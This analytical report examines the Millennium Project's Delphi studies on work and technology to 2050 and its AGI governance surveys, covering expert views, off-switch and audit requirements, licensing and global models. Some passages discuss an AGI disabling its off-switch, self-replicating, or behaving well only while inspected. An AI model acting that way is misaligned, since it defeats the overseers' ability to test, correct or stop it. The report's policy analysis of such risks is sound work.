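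Workshop participants also proposed that governments open a discussion about unconditional basic income with business, scientists, educators and the rest of society. They said governments should direct tax revenue towards disadvantaged people and discuss with business how to regulate finance, especially where it feeds bubbles such as those in property. They wanted schools to leave more room for creativity and teach people to learn by themselves. They also suggested that Western cultures might learn from indigenous societies, which have a completely different idea of work.

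Daheim and Schoon noticed that the academics worked from theoretical concepts, while the practitioners wanted to know how to handle change in their own organisations. Participants across the groups said that change would need a crisis to set it off. Hardly any of the proposals had a date or a cost, so they needed a good deal of rewriting before a panel could rate them.

### What the panels rated

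Each field had its own real-time Delphi. Panellists rated how effective each action could be, if implemented, in improving "long-range work-technology prospects" by 2050, and how feasible it was to implement in time to have a substantial effect by then. Three panels used a scale of 1 to 5. The government and science panels used 1 to 10 because participants had asked for a wider scale.

The education panel had over 150 people from 40 countries (The Millennium Project, *RTDelphi results*, 2018), and the government panel had 121 from 43 countries (The Millennium Project, *Results from the Real-Time Delphi on government actions*, 2018). The table lists each action with its average effectiveness first and its average feasibility second.

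| Field | Actions | Panel | Rated most effective | Rated least effective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government (1–10) | 22 | 121 | A national agency to forecast and assess technology: 7.12, 6.51 | A tax on the work of robots and other new technologies: 5.84, 5.80 |
| Business and labour (1–5) | 19 | No firm count | Ways for companies and employees to create ethical, aesthetic and social value: 3.57, 3.03 | A "World Cyber Game" to explore self-employment: 2.64, 3.21 |
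| Science and technology (1–10) | 15 | About 145–165 | Leaders in science explain current science and future technology to the public: 7.41, 6.69 | Space migration as insurance for human survival: 5.86, 5.08 |
| Education (1–5) | 20 | Over 150 | More focus on creativity, critical thinking, ethics and related abilities: 4.18, 3.26 | A curriculum that makes self-employment normal: 3.01, 2.93 |
| Culture, arts and media (1–5) | 17 | About 145–165 | Turn libraries, old post offices and similar places into creative hubs: 3.69, 3.51 | An "Integrity Idol" contest modelled on popular television: 2.91, 2.95 |

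The four panels with known sizes add up to about 580 people. The Millennium Project thanks "some 500" people for taking part across all nine Delphis, so many people probably served on more than one panel.

If the 1–5 scale is rescaled to 1–10, the creativity action scores about 8.2, the highest of all 93. Most of the other scores are close together. In government, the highest and lowest differ by only 1.28 points. In business, the fifth and sixth actions differ by 0.02, but the executive summary omits the sixth because it lists only the top five in each field. The published tables include no measure of spread, so a middling average could mean indifference or strong disagreement.

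The top five are also ranked on effectiveness alone. If feasibility counted equally, three of the top five government actions would drop out of the list, and an online platform where citizens offer their skills would rank first (6.86 for effectiveness, 7.17 for feasibility). It probably scored high on feasibility because such platforms already existed, as several panellists pointed out. One also warned of a race to the bottom on pay.

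The tax on robots, the curriculum for self-employment and the cyber game were each rated lowest in their field. These low ratings are more surprising than the high ones, because all three actions fit the third scenario, which includes robot taxes and mass self-employment.

Panellists had good objections to the tax on robotic work. Such work is hard to define, and one panellist asked whether digital assistants like Siri were already doing it. Another preferred to tax profits. One who had spent a lifetime trying to bring about a robotic revolution, so that nobody would need to work, called the tax disastrous. On self-employment, a panellist wrote that people were once exploited by a patron, but "now you exploit yourself and call it freedom". Others thought self-employment unworkable without a living wage or a basic income.

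The panels still gave some support to the third scenario. The culture panel's top five actions included building social movements around themes including self-employment "as new norm" and the self-actualization economy. In the business field, implementing a basic income once a country could afford it ranked tenth of 19 actions.

The lowest possible rating was 1, even for a panellist who thought an action would do harm. This matters for proposals like the robot tax and an action on systems of learning from birth to age three. One panellist expected the learning action to be an "absolute disaster" for children's creativity, but its average effectiveness rating of 3.25 looks like mild approval.

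### Valuable but unlikely

The panels rated 76 of the 93 actions as more effective than feasible. The comments are more useful here than the averages because they explain what obstacles the panellists expected. But staff condensed the comments, so a reader can't tell how many panellists raised each objection.

The government panel considered international standards for both narrow and general AI, with an enforcement system that might resemble the International Atomic Energy Agency. It rated this proposal 6.72 for effectiveness and 5.62 for feasibility. The science panel rated a similar proposal 7.08 for effectiveness and 5.83 for feasibility.

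Sceptics argued that AI research is much easier to enter than nuclear energy, so inspectors would have far more to watch. Countries had a strategic reason to stay out, and those that joined might hide their projects. One panellist thought cooperation might require a "Hiroshima-scale AI disaster". Another objected that the IAEA had no enforcement powers and suggested the World Trade Organization as a better model. An enforceable rule would also need a legal boundary between narrow and general AI, and any boundary drawn in 2018 might look comical by 2050.

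Supporters asked what the world would be like without atomic standards. Their question supports having an agency but does little to address the concern about hidden projects. Five years later, the Millennium Project asked the Phase 2 panel about a much more detailed version of the idea.

**Training for politicians.** The government panel rated training politicians before they take office at 6.93 for effectiveness and 5.80 for feasibility. Some panellists cited the Finnish parliament's Committee for the Future as proof that such training could work. Others replied that voters choose politicians for their connection with ordinary people, so candidates have little reason to spend time on courses. People already in office would oppose a programme with enforcement powers and ignore one without them. One commenter said Americans might find such training undemocratic or manipulative.

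**Lifelong learning.** Two panels rated nearly the same proposal, that governments, employers and unions should design lifelong learning together. The government panel gave it 7.11 for effectiveness and 6.15 for feasibility on a 1–10 scale. The education panel considered it about as effective but less feasible, with ratings that would be about 7.1 and 5.3 on the same scale.

The gap may partly reflect doubts that panellists raised in their comments. One said industry had no interest in paying to keep workers' skills up to date, and others thought the three parties would protect their own interests. Part of the gap may also come from the different scales and the slightly different wording, as only the government version included forecasts of future skills.

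Even the government panel's favourite action, the technology forecasting agency, drew serious doubts. Politicians focused on the short term might ignore it, and if it gained influence, lobbyists would try to capture it. Some panellists thought Finland's committee had avoided capture because it has members from the full range of parties and no money to hand out.

### What the staff's choices could have changed

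The press release describes the 93 actions as the results of the workshops. The Millennium Project's 2018 notice more accurately describes them as distilled by staff from the workshops and the scenarios. The tables don't show which actions came from the workshops and which from the scenarios.

Some of the actions clearly came from Glenn's scenarios, so the panels were partly rating his own ideas. Personal AI avatars that look for work, databases of future jobs and the International Science and Technology Organization were all in his stories before they were on the list of actions. So was the first education action, to make increasing intelligence a national objective, which Zugasti lists as a feature of the third scenario.

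It is hard to trace where a suggestion came from, as the Berlin results show. Participants there expected people to identify less with their work and more with who they are and what they do. One of the culture actions is very similar, which is to replace "my job is my identity" with an identity based on "how I invent my life". But the Berlin groups had just been working with a scenario about a self-actualising economy, so they may have taken the idea from Glenn and passed it back to him, or the action may have come directly from the scenario.

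Other Berlin proposals, on regulating finance, preventing property bubbles and indigenous ideas of work, are not among the 93 actions. Perhaps no other workshop raised them, or staff thought them too far from the subject. In the 2019 draft, The Millennium Project promised an annex with the workshop reports, which would have helped to explain the omissions, but the final report's table of contents doesn't list one.

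Staff also decided which ideas to combine into one action, and this could easily have changed the ratings. The highest-rated education action combines creativity, critical thinking, human relations, philosophy, entrepreneurship, art, self-employment, social harmony, ethics, values and self-knowledge. The lowest-rated one is about self-employment alone. A panellist who wanted more emphasis on philosophy but not on self-employment had no way to express that. If staff had listed the subjects separately, the panel would probably have rated some much higher than others.

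Vague wording may also have raised the ratings of some actions. "By 2050 introduce a global system for resource sharing" was rated 6.91, which put it in the government panel's top five. It covers scientific knowledge, technology and labour but does not specify who would share what, so panelists could approve of it without considering whether their own country would lose patents or workers.

Some ideas appear more than once, so there are fewer than 93 distinct ideas. A new social contract appears in three fields, basic income appears in two, and both the government and science panels rated a technology assessment agency.

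A few actions would also benefit the Millennium Project. One would give every country its own version of the organisation's State of the Future Index. Another would make the study available to cultural leaders, and the culture panel rated this action the most feasible in its field, at 3.54.

The panels suggested another 118 actions, more than they had been asked to rate. No panel scored these. Some are more concrete than the actions on the official list. For example, one education panellist proposed prestigious prizes for tradespeople, whose work others take for granted, and wanted bricklayers to sign the walls they build.

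In the executive summary, The Millennium Project says the actions together "will make the transition to a new economics more humane, peaceful, and equitable". The panels rated each action only on its own, however, and some might compete for the same money or work against each other. Several panellists feared, for example, that requiring countries to coordinate before introducing a basic income would only delay it.

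### What came of the list later

Glenn's 2025 book on AGI governance returns to the actions near its end, in a section about making the future of work "more successful in the AGI future". The section covers all five fields in about six pages, and a short passage on how AGI could lead to the self-actualization economy follows. Here the actions are meant for a future with AGI, whereas in 2018 the panels considered how to improve work by 2050 in a world where AGI was only one of many new technologies. Their ratings therefore can't show which actions would work best if AGI arrived by 2030. Slow measures, such as reforming school curricula, would presumably lose the most effectiveness under the shorter deadline.

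A smaller, more practical project from 2026 concerns the "twin transition", the simultaneous shift to digital technology and a greener economy. 4CF, the company that hosts the Polish Node, advertised for experts on the subject in April. The Millennium Project's *Expertise needed for the Twin Transition and the future of work project* (2026) describes a study of the qualifications employers will need in Mazowieckie, Poland's largest regional economy. The study is part of an EU-funded national programme to modernise vocational education and lifelong learning.

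The plan was for 18 international experts to take part in a one-week real-time Delphi in mid-May, for a fee of $200 each. They would log in two or three times, for 30 to 45 minutes each time, to evaluate and discuss a set of research theses. Asking them to return is sensible because it gives them a reason to reconsider their answers. But 18 is a small panel, and experts from abroad may know little about employers around Warsaw, so their answers would be most useful alongside evidence from those employers.

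The project attempts something close to two of the 93 actions, forecasting which skills people will need and bringing job market information into education, though it doesn't test the actions themselves. The education panel rated the second action 3.45 for effectiveness and 3.35 for feasibility. One panel member objected that they had "never encountered an accurate job market prediction". A forecast for one region can at least be compared with the skills its employers later hire for, which is a much easier test than waiting until 2050.

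## What did the 55 AGI experts say?

The 55 contributors to Phase 1 disagreed about many of the ideas the panel later rated, including whether governments should regulate AGI at all. One would allow an invasion to stop a country from building a dangerous AI, while another wanted no regulation.

The Millennium Project arranged its 22 questions in four groups: how AGI might arise, which values it should have, how the world could govern it, and how people could keep control of it. It printed 31 answers on the path from today's AI to AGI, but only seven on the enforcement powers a UN convention would need. Sundar Pichai, the head of Google, is listed as a contributor but has no printed answers. The Millennium Project also printed two answers from ChatGPT, which it did not list as a contributor.

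### Positions without counts

In June 2023 The Millennium Project planned to put all the views "on the table" and then look for consensus and divergence. The published report gives no counts, so readers can see which positions exist but not how common they are. Glenn's February 2023 paper for the European Commission, *Artificial General Intelligence Issues and Opportunities*, had listed a question about how far AGI thought leaders agreed on the governance issues, but that question is not among the 22.

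Readers have drawn opposite conclusions from the experts' answers. Heinonen and Pättikangas found that many contributors opposed regulating AGI's development. But their slides also include a proposal from the Finnish futurist Osmo Kuusi, who cites the experts' statements as grounds for a UN agency on AGI.

A few people answered far more questions than the rest, so counting the printed answers would overrepresent their views. Ben Goertzel, who distrusts government regulation, answered 21 of the 22. An anonymous OECD retiree, who thinks superintelligence could cause human extinction and wants very strong controls, answered 19. Bill Gates and Max Tegmark each appear once.

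The Millennium Project's press release makes some views look more widely held than they were. For example, it lists as a key finding that governance may need extraordinary enforcement powers, "potentially including military capabilities", but that idea comes mainly from the retired OECD contributor.

### How and when AGI might arise

| Contributor | Estimate in 2023 |
|---|---|
| Bart Selman, Cornell University | Possible by 2025 |
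| Anonymous, retired from the OECD | Possibly within 1–5 years |
| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | A few years, maybe within a decade |
| Geoffrey Hinton, formerly of Google | 20 years or less, and possibly 5 |
| Stuart Russell, Berkeley | About 20 years, or considerably longer |

The experts were not all predicting the same thing. Lambert Hogenhout of the UN Secretariat expected that AGI would not arrive at a single moment, because people would keep redefining it as AI improved. The dispute in 2026 over whether AGI has arrived fits his prediction well.

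Contributors also disagreed about how to build AGI. Gabriel Mukobi, a doctoral student at Stanford, thought large language models were already close to AGI. Goertzel and Pedro Domingos of the University of Washington expected AGI to require combining several kinds of AI. Yann LeCun of Meta wanted developers to abandon generative models and use an architecture called JEPA.

The retired OECD contributor said the route to AGI matters for governance. If AGI requires a huge increase in scale, regulators need to watch only a few AI companies, cloud providers and chip makers. If better algorithms are enough, they may have to police a very large number of developers.

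Views on the main danger varied just as widely. Eliezer Yudkowsky, founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave 17 reasons why AGI is a more serious problem than nuclear weapons, including that bombs don't improve or copy themselves. Domingos worried more about incompetent systems already making important decisions, and concluded that "Smart AI is safe AI". Greater intelligence may prevent ordinary errors, but it doesn't address Yudkowsky's fear of a system that is very competent at pursuing the wrong goal.

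### Values, alignment and rights

Alignment means getting an AI to act on human intentions and values. Goertzel thought researchers had already solved it in theory, since a chatbot could usually describe what an ethical person would do. He thought the real problem was that companies and governments would direct AI towards their own ends. Yudkowsky agreed that a superintelligence would know what people want, but thought the whole difficulty was making it care. "We don't know how to do it. We should stop," he wrote after ten years of work on the problem.

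Russell proposed building AI that remains uncertain about human preferences. Such a system would have a reason to ask permission before doing something risky and to let people switch it off. Connor Leahy, who runs the alignment company Conjecture, thought full alignment was too hard to achieve on a first attempt and aimed for "boundedness", which means knowing what a system can't or won't do before it runs.

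Several contributors recommended their own projects. Goertzel, for example, wanted AGI to develop on decentralised networks like the one he runs. David Kelley of AGI Lab offered an ethical theory called SSIVA in answer to six questions. Their ideas may be good, but these answers are not independent assessments of them.

Goertzel said AGI should have rights once it can choose whether to enter a social contract. He foresaw a problem with voting, because AIs could copy themselves until they outnumbered humans. Domingos considers AGI an optimisation system and called the idea of giving it rights "just ridiculous". Russell would grant no rights unless people learned enough about sentience to confidently attribute it to machines.

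### National and global rules

The most familiar model was the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which promotes peaceful nuclear energy and inspects for weapons programmes. Gary Marcus of New York University wanted a well-funded global body along these lines, partly to spare companies 193 different sets of national rules. Russell thought it would be a start.

Hogenhout saw some value in such an agency but gave good reasons why it would be harder to set up than the IAEA. Nuclear bombs already existed when governments created the IAEA, whereas nobody knew what AI would be able to do in five or ten years. AI also needs no rare materials, and no clear line separates its safe uses from its dangerous ones.

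Others had different starting points:

- Irakli Beridze, who heads a UN centre on AI and robotics, pointed to the Chemical Weapons Convention because the chemical industry took part in its negotiation.
- An anonymous member of a Chinese technology association wanted companies to have the same standing as governments.
- Goertzel preferred voluntary agreements among companies and researchers, which could adapt faster than treaties, though he expected companies to break them too.
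- Kelley wanted to remove all regulation of AI.

### Audits and misuse

The Millennium Project assumed in one question that audits would have to be continuous, because an AGI could keep changing after approval. Goertzel considered this a manageable technical problem and said his company TrueAGI was working on it. Francesca Rossi, who leads IBM's work on AI ethics, wanted audits to cover the uses of AI but not research, since restricting research might slow the discovery of better alignment methods.

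On crime and terrorism, Beridze described training police to recognise and counter criminal uses of AI. Dale Moore, a US defence consultant, expected good AI systems to patrol for bad ones. The retired OECD contributor worried most about doomsday cults that want humanity to die out, because the threat of punishment or shared disaster wouldn't deter them.

### Can anyone govern AGI before understanding it?

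Domingos thought it dangerous for policymakers to regulate a technology "that they don't understand". He argued that a law is a fixed set of rules, so it would forbid some things it should allow and allow some it should forbid. Hinton wanted developers to run many small experiments while a system was still under control, since programmers often find that they understood less than they thought. An anonymous Chinese contributor would let companies develop the technology first and intervene when misuse had serious consequences.

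Yudong Yang of Alibaba's research institute replied, in effect, that this could be too late. Regulation usually follows a disaster, but after the first AGI disaster the AGI might be in control. Russell put the burden of proof on developers. If they couldn't prove that a design would remain safe, he argued, governments should allow only kinds of AI that could be proved safe, such as systems that answer yes or no by sound logical or probabilistic reasoning. Taken literally, this rule would have excluded the large language models of 2023.

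A limit on computing power would partly avoid the problem. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who funds work on AI risk, noted that inspectors could measure how many operations go into a model without knowing how it works. But somebody would still have to guess where to set the limit, and better algorithms could make the limit obsolete.

Much of this dispute depends on whether people could recover from the first serious mistake. If they could, it makes sense to learn from experience and regulate later. But if one failure could be final, regulators can't safely wait for full understanding, and a crude limit may be better than none.

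### Could a global body enforce rules?

Goertzel thought global control of AGI would take "1984-style fascist enforcement", since AI runs on ordinary computers and would need fewer of them as it improved. The retired OECD contributor wanted "ultimate and absolute enforcement powers", including the right to invade a country and replace its leaders. They largely agree on how much power complete control would require, but disagree about whether the danger justifies it.

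The retired contributor recognised that someone could take over the global body and abuse it, and so said that its mandate should cover only the risk of extinction and that it would need strong checks. The contributor considered even a worldwide surveillance dictatorship "arguably preferable to extinction". That argument depends on how strong the case is that extinction is a real danger and that the dictatorship would prevent it.

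Beridze and Yang proposed more conventional institutions. Beridze wanted a verification system that all countries trusted, and Yang wanted inspections, fines and sanctions. Others wanted to control the hardware. Mukobi suggested keeping track of chips and the machines that make them, while Russell thought computers would eventually have to run only code that was certifiably safe.

A later essay, *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, challenges Goertzel's claim about ordinary computers. An advanced AI chip such as NVIDIA's H100 costs about $40,000, so rules for such chips needn't affect phones or laptops. Combining many weaker chips works badly, and the largest successful decentralised training run had reached only about 0.1% of the scale of the leading models. This is a good reply for systems that need enormous computing power, but it doesn't answer his concern that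 later systems may need much less. The same chips also do much harmless work, so inspectors may need to look closely at what their owners are doing.

Yudkowsky's aim is much the same as in 2023, but his published position has moved from a call to stop to a detailed plan for enforcing a stop, which others can now criticise. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published on If Anyone Builds It, the website of his 2025 book with Nate Soares, would let only parties to the treaty own chips that could lead to superintelligence if unsupervised. Some AI work far from that level could continue under international supervision.

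### Does competition between the US and China leave room for agreement?

Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montréal was optimistic that China would "come to the table", because it had moved fastest on regulation and because both democracies and authoritarian governments were afraid of losing control. He also pointed out that the US and the Soviet Union signed nuclear treaties during the Cold War. Russell argued that winning the race would bring no benefit unless safety was assured everywhere.

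An anonymous contributor from the Russian Academy of Science disagreed: "No true serious global cooperation is possible." The contributor argued that the US and China would do anything to keep their lead, and that a supposedly global system could be a way for the leader to hold back everyone else. Goertzel expected governments to sign treaties and then break them. Gates worried that a pause would stop only "the good guys".

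None of the six Chinese contributors called agreement with the US impossible, though so small a group is weak evidence of what Beijing would accept. One, from the China Institute of Contemporary International Relations, suggested that experts draft rules first, as they did for cyberwarfare in the Tallinn Manual, and that governments then try to turn those rules into a treaty. Shaoqun Chen, a technology executive in Shenzhen, wanted governments to abandon "Cold War-like" competition, but he doubted that treaties could prevent monopolies.

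Bengio's and Russell's arguments work only if the US and Chinese governments both believe losing control of AGI is a serious danger. A government that considers it unlikely may still prefer to race. The retired OECD contributor therefore wanted to start with shared evidence about the risk, then move in stages from US law to an agreement with China and then to a universal one. The US and China might also share an interest in keeping advanced AI from spreading to other countries, which could help them agree but would give those countries less reason to join a universal agreement.

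*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a proposal from MIRI, also begins with a coalition led by the US and China. It assumes that they don't trust each other, so it relies on tracking AI chips to verify limits on training. Verification could address the fear of cheating, but it can't by itself give either country a reason to sign.

### From answers to survey items

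The Phase 2 questionnaire reused some answers almost word for word. Goertzel had recommended an AGI with a "rich self-reflective and compassionate capability", and The Millennium Project asked the panel to rate that recommendation. Beridze had said that the verification systems of the nuclear, chemical and biological weapons treaties deserved study but had major drawbacks for AI. The Millennium Project included learning from those systems as a survey item but left out the drawbacks.

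A third item calls for built-in audit software that pauses an AGI after an unexpected action and triggers an evaluation of what went wrong. Its closest match in Phase 1 is one of ChatGPT's two answers. Much of that answer closely follows Glenn's February paper, including a warning that repeated patches could build up and create new anomalies. Someone had probably given ChatGPT the paper or a prompt based on it. If so, an idea of Glenn's reached the survey through a chatbot's answer that was collected alongside the experts' views.

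At least ten of the 41 items have close counterparts in the same paper, including a log like a flight recorder, a ban on subliminal manipulation and an off-switch that the AGI can't disable. About half of the 22 questions were in it too. The paper came out before the team had finished collecting answers, so the experts may not have supplied all of these ideas.

Two of the survey's five governance models are linked to particular contributors. In slides for its Dubai meeting, The Millennium Project (2023) credited Yudkowsky with the proposal to put the most powerful AI chips in a few internationally supervised centres, though his printed Phase 1 answers do not include it. The description of the decentralised model includes Goertzel's SingularityNET as an example.

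## Which rules and institutions for AGI did the panel favour?

The Phase 2 panel rated rules for how an AGI should behave more highly than the institutions that would enforce them. Three quarters of respondents gave top marks to a rule that no AGI may disable its human-controlled off-switch. Only 39% gave top marks to national licensing, the central part of the system they were rating, and none of the five models for global governance got support from more than a bare majority.

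In a late 2023 survey, The Millennium Project asked participants to rate 41 possible requirements for governing nonmilitary AGI on a scale that went up to 10. Participants also rated how effective five governance models would be, from "very low" to "very high", and could describe a model of their own.

### The system they were rating

Most of the requirements are parts of a single licensing system. A company that wants to release an AGI applies to its own government for a licence and has to prove that the AGI is safe. A national agency audits the AGI. In slides for its Dubai meeting, held while the survey was open, The Millennium Project proposed using simulations to test whether the AGI acts on agreed values. The UN agency certifies that each country's licensing procedure is good enough, but doesn't issue licences itself.

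Glenn concluded in his February 2023 paper that the audit software must stay connected to an AGI and evolve with it, because the AGI could rewrite itself after approval. If the AGI failed a check, an automatic off-switch would shut it down, or Interpol would freeze it under powers granted by a treaty.

One panellist proposed international aviation as a model. Each country licenses its own pilots and mechanics and approves aircraft parts, and the UN coordinates the national rules. This is a good precedent for dividing the work between countries and the UN, but AGI may be harder to inspect because, unlike an aircraft, it could redesign itself between inspections.

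Glenn thought a governance system had to keep up with AGI, work in every country and be in place before the first AGI. He admitted that meeting all three conditions seemed impossible, but pointed out that people had once thought the same about human flight and landing on the Moon.

### The highest and lowest ratings

| Requirement | Share of 9s and 10s |
|---|---|
| An AGI cannot disable the human-controlled off-switch or prevent human intervention | 75% |
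| An AGI must identify itself as AI, never as a person | 74% |
| No unauthorised person or machine may operate or change an AGI | 73% |
| People and automatic systems can turn off an AGI that breaks its operating rules | 70% |
| No manipulation of people by subliminal or psychological techniques | 68% |
| No changes to historical data or records | 66% |
| The UN agency can address and deter dangerous AGI arms races | 66% |
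| An AGI cannot turn its own power switch, or another AGI's, on or off | 66% |
| Proof that an AGI can shut down automatically if it breaks the rules | 65% |
| *The 23 requirements in between* | 40–60% |
| National licensing procedures, with a "trust label" | 39% |
| Protocols for interactions between AGIs from different countries and companies | 39% |
| An independent system like the UN's climate panel, the IPCC, monitors compliance with licences | 38% |
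| The UN agency can intercept the chips and electricity of serious repeat offenders | 38% |
| Users keep a log, like a flight recorder, that can recreate a decision | 33% |
| UN governance software in every AGI, with updates like those for anti-virus software | 33% |
| Embedded software connects every AGI to governance systems for real-time auditing | 29% |
| An AGI has a "rich self-reflective and compassionate capability" | 29% |
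| The UN agency's designers learn from arms-control verification | 28% |

Four of the nine most popular requirements are about switching an AGI off, and two of them seem to conflict. One is that an AGI must shut down automatically after breaking a rule, and the other is that it must not use its own power switch. Having separate software control the switch could resolve this, but panellists also disagreed about whether an AGI should ever be able to turn itself off. One would allow it unless the AGI was running critical infrastructure. Others warned that a sudden shutdown could do serious damage, or that an attacker could trigger one. A possible compromise, suggested in one comment, was to switch off only parts of the AGI.

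The Millennium Project sorted the requirements into rules for AGI, conditions for certifying national licences, and designs for the UN agency. The share of ratings that were 9 or 10 averaged 56% across the 13 rules, 52% across the 14 conditions and 46% across the 14 designs. One panellist said they gave a set of rules higher marks because the rules were clear and applied strictly to the AGI. Building limits into the machine seemed more realistic to the panellist than the other proposals.

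Aims also scored higher than methods, which give people more to object to. The item on a UN agency deterring arms races got 66%, although it included no method for doing so. Intercepting an offender's chips and electricity, one of the few concrete enforcement methods listed, got 38%.

Some differences may come from wording. Requiring an AGI to identify itself as AI got 74%, but the nearly identical requirement to specify that its output came from an AGI got only 60%. Built-in audit software that would pause the AGI after unexpected behaviour got 55%, while software that would connect the AGI to governance systems for constant auditing got 29%. Panellists may have preferred software that stops a machine to software that reports to a government. Different people may also have answered the two questions.

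Wide support for a requirement doesn't show that it would work, either. Sixty percent gave top marks to respecting the three laws of robotics from Isaac Asimov's fiction, under which robots must not harm people, must obey them, and must protect themselves, in that order of priority. One panellist pointed out that the laws are a plot device and that Asimov himself repeatedly made fun of their contradictions.

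### What did a 10 mean?

The requirement questions were about what "should" be included, so participants could have been rating either how good an idea was or how practical. Panels in the work study had rated effectiveness and feasibility separately, but here panellists made up their own criteria. One liked the idea of UN governance software but gave it a 7 because it seemed unrealistic. In another comment, a panellist gave a 7 to an AGI that can distinguish how people act from how they should act, because this was worth striving for even if unrealistic. The same panellist gave a 10 to monitoring for early signs of superintelligence, mostly to make discussion of the idea more likely.

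The Millennium Project published only the share of 9s and 10s, so the two 7s don't appear in the results and the tactical 10 counts in full.

The number of people behind each share is unpublished, but the model questions allow a rough estimate. Between 179 and 190 people rated each model, for a total of 920 ratings. If about 180 people also answered each of the six sets of requirements, and the organisers counted each set as one answer, these questions would account for about 2,000 of the survey's 2,109 answers. Comments could account for the rest. Most shares therefore probably represent well over a hundred people.

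### The panel's own objections

Many comments were about enforcement. One panellist noted that international bodies had struggled to control land mines, chemical weapons and nuclear proliferation, even though inspectors could physically examine the weapons. Another thought, as Goertzel had in Phase 1, that ordinary computers were enough for AI, so only severe limits on owning them would work.

Compulsory rules might also drive developers underground. One panellist proposed giving developers who volunteer for monitoring early access to the best chips and research. This is among the most practical ideas in the comments because it gives developers a reason to stay visible. It would work only while they needed something regulators could offer, so the panellist wanted to start before better algorithms reduced the need for advanced chips.

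Participants disagreed about how much power the UN should have. Some wanted an agency that could only persuade and make declarations, while others wanted sanctions. One participant thought trade blocs and military alliances had far more leverage over research than the UN.

Supporters of the user log pointed out that plane crashes were much harder to explain before aircraft carried flight recorders. Critics said the log could lead to privacy violations and asked who would receive all the data. The comparison is imperfect because a flight recorder covers a crew at work, while a log of AGI use could include medical questions and private letters. Glenn's 2023 paper described a less intrusive version that would record changes to the AGI's neural network but "not all activity".

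Forty percent of respondents gave the highest rating to letting the UN agency make random inspections of an AGI's code, though companies would also want to protect their secrets. One panellist expected some countries to refuse and suggested giving access to national agencies, which would then report to the UN. Another thought it nearly impossible to audit training data that might run to trillions of tokens, the small pieces of text a model learns from.

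**Provable alignment.** Fifty-seven percent of respondents gave the highest rating to requiring developers to prove safety before certification, and 50% gave it to proof that an AGI is aligned with international principles such as UNESCO's. One panellist didn't see what would count as proof, since people can't even prove that another person shares their values. Another called provable AGI a fantasy and argued that outsiders can judge a mind only by its actions.

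If so, inspectors could still test how an AGI behaves, but it might behave well only during the test. Glenn had listed this as an open problem in his paper, asking whether anyone could stop an algorithm from learning how inspectors evaluate it. One panellist proposed starting more modestly, with a few red lines, such as self-replication or advising terrorists on bioweapons, and requiring formal proof that the AGI won't cross them. Developers would then at least know what they have to prove, although a proof about a system that rewrites itself might not stay valid for long.

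One panellist wrote that what counts as compassionate depends on culture and that regulators should therefore use measures they can quantify. Another worried that a capability for compassion would make manipulation and deceit easier.

### What the executive summary recommends

The executive summary contains 38 recommendations for developers, governments, the UN and users, in addition to the governance models. Staff put learning from arms-control treaties at the top of the UN's list, although it had the lowest share of all 41 requirements. Deterring arms races, the most popular item from the same question, is tenth of eleven. Compassion is on the developers' list, and the user log is on both the governments' and the users' lists.

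None of the 38 recommendations is that people must be able to turn an AGI off, even though the two requirements closest to this got 75% and 70%. The nearest recommendation is that an AGI must not be able to operate its own power switch "without some predetermined procedure". The item the panel rated did not include that exception.

Staff changed other items too, perhaps because of the comments. The ban on manipulation now has an exception for mutual consent, as in a weight-loss programme. A panellist had objected that promoting healthy behaviour could count as manipulation. Another item had called for putting UN software in every AGI, and staff changed it to "consider" doing so for certified ones. The revisions are sensible, but the panel never voted on them.

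The Millennium Project also writes that most of the panel agreed that governance must be both global and national, with businesses, academics and NGOs involved throughout. No rating question measured this. The closest question was about a multi-stakeholder model, which only half of respondents rated highly.

In its August 2026 press release, The Millennium Project promises readers the regulations and governance "that will be necessary". The ratings don't support this, since 20 of the 41 requirements got top marks from half of respondents or fewer. The summary introduces its lists more cautiously, as things that "should be considered", and such a list can reasonably include unpopular ideas. But the section's title, "Executive Summary of Recommendations", presents them as recommendations.

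Licensing is the most important example. In June 2024, The Millennium Project's *Briefing Sheet on Governing AGI* (2024) called for draft text to authorise a national AGI licensing system in the US and recommended using Phase 2 to help think it through. The 39% for licensing is weak support for making it the main demand, though it doesn't show that the panel opposed licensing.

### Five models of global governance

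Participants rated the effectiveness of these models:

- A multi-stakeholder body, or TransInstitution, works with a system of narrow AIs. Each AI handles particular requirements and reports continually to the people in the body and in national agencies.
- A UN AGI agency leads, while the International Telecommunication Union, the World Trade Organization and the UN Development Programme manage some functions.
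- AGI emerges from the interactions of many developers, on networks such as SingularityNET, and nobody owns it.
- Countries put all the most powerful AI chips into a limited number of computing centres under international supervision, and a treaty gives every member equal rights of access.
- A UN AI agency has one division for narrow AI, including the most advanced current models, and another for AGI.

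| Model | Very high | High | 50/50 | Low | Very low | Total | High or very high | Mean (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-stakeholder body | 30 | 60 | 54 | 27 | 8 | 179 | 51% | 3.43 |
| Several UN agencies | 25 | 60 | 54 | 33 | 12 | 184 | 47% | 3.29 |
| Decentralised AGI | 30 | 54 | 57 | 26 | 20 | 187 | 45% | 3.26 |
| Pooled AI chips | 25 | 50 | 41 | 41 | 23 | 180 | 42% | 3.07 |
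| Two UN divisions | 25 | 53 | 63 | 26 | 23 | 190 | 41% | 3.16 |

These are the published percentages, but two are about a point too high because The Millennium Project added figures it had already rounded. The multi-stakeholder body's actual share is 50.3%. Ranking the models by mean rating, from 1 for "very low" to 5 for "very high", reverses the order of the last two.

The whole ranking rests on small differences. For the multi-stakeholder body, 90 of 179 people chose one of the top two ratings, against 78 of 190 for the two UN divisions. That is 50.3% against 41.1%, a gap of about 9 points. If these were two independent random samples, the standard error of the gap (roughly, how much it would typically vary by chance) would be:

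√(0.503 × 0.497 / 179 + 0.411 × 0.589 / 190) ≈ 0.052, or 5.2 points

A rough 95% interval, about two standard errors either way, runs from −1 to 19 points. It includes zero, so even the gap between first and last could be due to chance.

Most participants probably rated both models, and the panel was not two independent random samples. The interval is therefore useful only as a reason not to give the order much weight.

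The panel had no clear favourite, but it was noticeably more sceptical about pooling chips. Opposition varied more than support, and pooling chips drew the most low ratings, with 36% choosing "low" or "very low", against 20% for the multi-stakeholder body. By the same rough calculation, that gap of 16 points has an interval from 7 to 25.

Panellists thought the pooled centres would be a tempting target for hackers and would take away the profits that pay for AGI development. Countries outside the treaty could still build an unregulated AGI. One participant asked what would happen if a host country's law, such as the US Patriot Act, required access to a centre.

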